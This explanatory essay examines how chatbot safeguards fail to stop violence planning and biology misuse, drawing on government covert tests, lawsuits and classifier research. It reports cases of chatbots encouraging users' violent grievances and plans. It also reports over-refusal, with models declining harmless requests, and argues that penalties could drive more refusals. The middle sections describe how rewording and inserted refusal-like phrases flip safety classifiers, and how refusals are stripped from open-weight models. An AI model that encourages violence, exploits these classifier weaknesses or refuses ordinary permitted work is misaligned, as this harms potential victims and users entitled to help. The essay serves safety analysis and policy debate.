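One kind of help is planning. The facts in a plan may all be public, but someone still has to choose among them, put them in order and fit them to a particular victim and place. Gates alleges that ChatGPT did this for his wife, and GAO's investigators got it to do something similar for an attack they had invented. Planning help would matter most to a person who is disorganised or easily discouraged. The defence that the information was already public doesn't address this help, because search engines don't hold plans for killing a particular person. Showing that the help made a difference would require evidence that the attacker followed the plan, and no such evidence is public in the Gates case.

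Speed also matters if violent intentions fade. Suppose that half of those who still want to hurt someone lose the urge each day. If planning takes four days, about 6% still want to go ahead at the end. If a chatbot cuts the planning to one day, 50% do, eight times as many. Any refusal that makes a person search for the information themselves would then have some value, even if they eventually found all of it.

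The known cases fit this only partly. The Florida student got a series of immediate answers in the last two hours, but he had asked whether the Oklahoma City bomber was right nearly a year earlier. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was describing gun violence eight months before her attack. Saving a few days of research probably changes little for people whose intentions last that long.

A chatbot's encouragement could matter more than the facts it provides, because encouragement affects whether people act at all. A search engine may lead people to the same facts, but without praising them for asking. Gates alleges that the chatbot agreed with his wife's grievances for months, and press accounts from Tumbler Ridge describe a chatbot that joined in violent fantasies. In April 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) simulated planning a shooting and wrote that ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave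 advice "with lots of encouragement" before it stopped cooperating.

It is hard to tell from a disturbing chat log whether the chatbot made matters worse, because people already dwelling on violence will have more violent conversations anyway. The chatbot should also be compared with the people a user might otherwise have talked to, rather than with a search engine. Without a chatbot, a lonely and angry person might have turned to a friend who talked them out of violence, or to an online forum where others urged them on. A chatbot could do either, and these records would miss the people it calmed down, just as they miss those who gave up after a refusal.

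Training a model to withhold dangerous facts would not prevent this kind of harm. A chatbot could decline every question about poison and still spend months agreeing with a user that their husband was an enemy. It would have to recognise where the conversation was heading and disagree, a skill that tests of refusal rates do not measure.

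## What refusals add when other safeguards surround them

A model's refusals can change sharply from one version to the next, and filters can hide the change. SecureBio found an example while testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it received on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. With the biology classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own refusals, an early version refused 2.1% of requests in one set of hazardous biology tasks, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

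| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| No biology safeguards | 0% |
| Early version, model refusals only | 2.1% |
| Updated version, model refusals only | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

The early version was slightly less permissive than the 2.1% figure implies. It sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and continued, though SecureBio warns that such help could still serve a harmful purpose. The model was also good at the tasks, scoring 69.8% without biology safeguards.

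All these versions used the same underlying model, so a difference in ability can't explain the jump from 2.1% to 100%. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, also saw refusals change within a single product. Its benchmark scores models on both refusing disguised hazardous tasks and completing routine research. A recent version of xAI's Grok 4.6 scored higher than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much higher than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. The improvement came mostly from the model rather than filters. So a product's name doesn't reliably indicate how well it refuses, and an update can make a test result out of date.

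Tests of the finished GPT-6.2 Astra would have missed the fault, because the classifiers blocked everything the model let through. This is a good reason both to have two layers and to test each one separately. SecureBio notes that classifiers can be bypassed by jailbreaks or switched off by developers for trusted users. In either case, the early version would have let through about 98% of the requests in this set.

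OpenAI knew which tasks had exposed the problem, so the updated version's perfect score on them is weak evidence about how it would handle others.

### The chance that both layers miss

Model-level and system-level safeguards together can work better than one layer alone on a broad set of requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems in the same test refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining both layers.

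How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two layers miss the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and a classifier wrongly passes 10%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets through both is

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

or 1%. If the classifier misses exactly the requests that the model misses, 10% get through and the second layer has added nothing.

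Real layers probably fall in between, because some requests are hard for both to catch. In the invented example below, each layer misses 2% of plain requests and 82% of reworded ones, so its overall miss rate is still 10%.

| Requests | Number | Each layer misses | Both miss | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Reworded | 100 | 82% | 67% | 67 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 6.8% | 68 |

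The errors are independent within each row, yet nearly seven times as many requests get through as the simple multiplication predicts. A user who always rewords has a 67% chance of getting through on each attempt, much higher than the average. Miss rates measured on a mixed set of requests are therefore a poor guide to how often someone who can choose the wording will succeed.

### Classifiers and wording

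The example assumes that rewording affects classifiers as well as refusals. This is plausible because many classifiers are small language models trained on labelled examples, and the experiments on refusal training show that such training can generalize poorly to new phrasing.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open classifiers from Meta, IBM and Google. They had a language model reword chatbot answers, kept the rewordings that preserved the meaning, and counted how often at least one of them changed a classifier's verdict. Rewording changed 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" labels to "safe", depending on the classifier, but less than 1% of confident "safe" labels to "unsafe". In one example, two polite refusals with the same meaning scored 0.98 and 0.41 for safety, on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold.

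The high percentages call for some caution. An answer counted as changed if any one of its rewordings altered the verdict. The confidently unsafe group probably contained few answers, since its percentages are round figures such as 75% and 60%. The answers also came from a test of toxic language, not of help with crime.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to give every rewording of an answer the same score, which reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. Using the plain average as the target score made the classifiers more consistent partly by pushing their scores towards "safe". A more cautious target avoided this and usually improved accuracy slightly. The gains were less consistent in writing styles that the training had not covered, where the larger IBM classifier got worse on two of three measures. Refusal training has much the same problem with styles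 it has not covered.

Refusal-like phrases can mislead classifiers too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used training datasets. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless", and in the other all but 114 of 19,750 were. Most of those labels were presumably right, but a classifier trained on them can learn to treat any answer containing a refusal as safe, whatever else it contains.

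To test this, the researchers added refusal-like phrases to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. The table shows the share of these answers for which at least one phrase changed the verdict from harmful to harmless, with neutral sentences for comparison.

| Classifier | Refusal-like phrases | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
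| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The phrases could reduce the share of harmful answers that WildGuard caught from 67% to about 30%. The two Nemotron classifiers probably did better because their training data included a wider variety of safe answers. Feng and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no retraining. Suppressing a small number of internal components reduced the average failure rate of seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%.

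This weakness could make the two layers tend to fail on the same requests. A chatbot that gives a warning and then answers anyway, as ChatGPT apparently did for the soldier in Las Vegas, mixes refusal-like language with help. A classifier with this weakness would be more likely to pass such an answer. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens in a deployed product.

The companies' own classifiers may well be better than these open ones, which have at most 9 billion parameters. Some of OpenAI's use the model's internal activity, so the wording of the answer should affect them less. But they depend on signals inside that same model, and in the HARC experiments one kind of jailbreak weakened the signals for both harm and refusal. In tests of deployed defences, AISI's automated attack got past Anthropic's filter at least 92% of the time. Adding layers makes an attacker work harder,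 but multiplying the layers' average miss rates greatly underestimates how much a deliberate attacker can get through.

### Bans and calls to the police

Suspending an account targets the person rather than the request, so its errors could depend less on wording than those of refusals. A reviewer who reads a month of messages might notice an aim that isn't clear from any single message.

These safeguards can act too late. GAO triggered refusals, removals or suspensions on all four platforms it tested and still got its attack plans. ABC News reports that the companies told GAO they have several layers of security, so the combination failed in these tests. A ban also works only if the company recognises the person when they return, which OpenAI failed to do when the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account.

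OpenAI can switch on stricter refusals for flagged users instead of banning them. A user flagged by mistake then loses a few answers rather than the whole account, so the company can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Calling the police on weak evidence is much harder to justify. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 accounts that a system has flagged for violent language, and ten belong to people who will later attack someone.

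| Threshold for referral | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible and imminent plan | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| Any sustained violent talk | 2,000 | 8 | 250 |

The lower threshold catches five more attackers but produces 1,950 more reports to the police, most of them about people who were angry, ill or writing fiction. Some of those people might stop telling anyone, including the chatbot, what they were thinking. But a rule that requires an imminent plan excludes people whose intentions build slowly, even though the police would have had the most time to act in those cases. In Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

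With a threshold between these two, the companies might refer people who describe a specific target or have obtained a weapon, even if they give no date. The companies and the police would have to share outcomes to find out whether that works better.

### Vetted users and downloaded copies

Companies can reserve fuller help for people whose identity and work they have checked, such as a virologist at a known laboratory, and keep strict settings for everyone else. Vetting works for biology and hacking because both fields have employers, qualifications and a manageable number of legitimate specialists. It makes little sense for ordinary violence, because people won't apply for permission to ask about kitchen knives or a building's opening hours.

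Vetted access also removes some safeguards on purpose. If a company switches off the classifiers for a trusted laboratory, anyone who steals the laboratory's login, or a scientist there with bad intentions, faces only the model's refusals. Refusals alone would have been a poor defence in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet a model that refuses all hazardous work defeats the purpose of vetting. The sensible compromise is probably to relax refusals only for the work a laboratory has described.

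A downloaded copy of an open-weight model has none of the surrounding safeguards, and its refusals are fragile because they rest on so little training that further training can remove them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones to teach four open-weight models without chat training to refuse. Two of the models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, then answered at most 2% of the plainly worded harmful requests in two tests.

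Refusals on open-weight models still affect people who use the model unaltered, perhaps through someone else's app. But once one person removes the refusals and posts the altered model, any novice can download it. The developer has little control over this after publishing the parameters, so deciding whether to publish them is its last real chance to prevent it.

### What stricter refusals cost

Kim and Kim mainly studied over-refusal. After training on ordinary refusals, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. They suspected the cause was the stock apology that opens most refusals, which appears so often alongside alarming words that a model may learn to connect the two. To test this, they trained copies of each model on the same refusals with only the apology, only the explanation for refusing, or both.

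The table shows the percentage of requests answered, with one figure for each of two tests.

| Refusals used in training | Llama: harmful | Llama: harmless | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 2, 2 | 39, 41 | 1, 0 | 49, 55 |
| Stock phrase only | 3, 2 | 48, 44 | 5, 1 | 56, 53 |
| Reason only | 2, 6 | 71, 60 | 4, 6 | 75, 77 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4, 5 | 80, 72 | 6, 8 | 83, 85 |

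Models trained on the usual kind of refusal answered only about half of the harmless questions or fewer. Training them on the reasons alone, without the stock phrase, raised that share considerably, and on average they did no worse on four sets of jailbreak-style requests. They did answer a few more plainly harmful requests. For Mistral's model, the share rose from about 0.5% to 7%, which is small beside the gain in harmless answers but is roughly a fourteenfold increase. Which comparison matters depends on how much damage a single answer could do.

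Commercial chatbots refuse far fewer harmless questions than these small models do. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice the 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, which may still be true overall. If a chatbot received ten million harmless biology questions a day, the increase would mean 110,000 more wrongful refusals daily. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists clinicians, students, teachers and researchers among the people such refusals affect.

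### Friction

The main benefit claimed for imperfect refusals is that they stop people who don't try very hard. An impulsive or merely curious person may give up after the first refusal, while a determined one keeps rewording. How much this is worth depends on how many people give up. If each attempt gets an answer with probability *q*, and a refused user tries again with probability *c*, the probability of eventually getting an answer is

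$$P = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)\,c}$$

Suppose a casual user tries again 30% of the time after a refusal and a determined one 95% of the time.

| Chance that one attempt gets an answer | Casual user eventually succeeds | Determined user eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 2% | 3% | 29% |

If these rates are roughly right, a refusal that fails half the time stops two in five casual users and hardly any determined ones. At a 10% failure rate, it stops six in seven casual users. Refusals are therefore worth having even if experts can always defeat them, and a chatbot that answers plain questions, as most did in the tests by CCDH and CNN, lacks this protection against casual users.

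The figures for how many people give up after a refusal are invented, because no published study appears to have measured this. RAND's hacking trial came closest, finding that about a fifth of its AI users kept trying after a refusal. But people acting on a violent impulse might give up sooner than those volunteers, or be too worked up to stop. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model, but it is unclear whether safeguards or engineering difficulties stopped them.

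The companies could answer much of this question from their own records. They can see whether a user who was refused stopped, reworded the request or changed the subject. They could also compare similar users who met stricter and looser refusals on low-risk borderline questions. They can't see whether a user left for a search engine or another chatbot, so the records would overstate the benefit unless researchers also surveyed some users.

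Someone who gives up on a chatbot may still carry out an attack. Friction probably helps most when the person's intention is weak or short-lived and the missing information is hard to find elsewhere, and least when someone already has a weapon and a grievance that has lasted for months.

### Hearings, crisis protocols and criminal penalties

Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked GAO to carry out its covert tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Her office also describes a bill for prize competitions that would reward advances in AI security and in understanding how models make decisions. Such research could help developers get models to refuse requests they already detect as harmful, but it would take years to reach products. The hearings can help sooner if senators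 ask the companies for data on what users do after a refusal.

Prosecutors have made more specific demands. On 3 December 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that would facilitate gun violence, such as how to get round a background check. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and publish and audit their firearm policies. They complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police. OpenAI says it does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, so the disagreement is partly about who decides when to alert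 them.

Their most promising idea is a "crisis protocol". If a user shows interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would switch to a restricted mode. The user could not undo this by reframing the conversation, because the restriction depends on what they have already revealed, not on how they phrase the next question. The protocol would have applied to many of the conversations in CCDH's tests.

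If a chatbot misread a novelist or a hunter having a bad week, the protocol would lock that person out with no way to explain. A time limit or a quick human review would reduce the harm from such mistakes. A determined user could still switch to another chatbot. The prosecutors also wrote to Meta and DeepSeek, which have both released open-weight models, but neither company can enforce a protocol on a copy running on someone's own computer.

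In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties against companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). The proposal covers companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). They would face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their activity in the state.

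Penalties would give companies a reason to fix failures that now cost them little. But they could also encourage too many refusals, because they punish wrong answers and not wrong refusals. If answering a question earns a company one cent and a conviction costs it $100 million, the company would be better off financially refusing any question with more than a one-in-ten-billion chance of leading to a conviction, including many about medicines, cars and locks. The "practical control" test could also favor developers of open-weight models, because a company that has given its model away controls neither its deployment nor its safety settings. And a prosecutor would presumably still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the crime, which is difficult when the same facts are easy to find online.

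A standard based on reasonable care would avoid some of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. A court would then consider whether the company had tested its safeguards and acted on warnings, and a single bad answer would not decide the case by itself. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough without regulation.

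### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has voluntarily taken steps that none of these proposals would require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing model launches among them. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment (how well it does what its developers intend). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing of them. If that is right, the safeguards should be ready before release, because a company can't take back answers its model has already given.

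Such delays affect only Anthropic's new models, so a novice can still use the existing ones or another company's. They are also voluntary, so Anthropic decides when to end them. Even so, they hurt Anthropic commercially because, as Amodei says in a passage that Lotz quotes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics of the essay have mostly worried about losing control of far more powerful future systems, rather than about novices using today's chatbots. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and an international agreement. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for the systems it is trying to build, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current ones, apart from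 their economic and social effects. That concession is hard to reconcile with GAO's four successes.

Amodei also wants a law that requires testing and auditing. Testing under such a law would have caught the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra only if the law gave testers access to a version of the model with the classifiers switched off, which SecureBio had.
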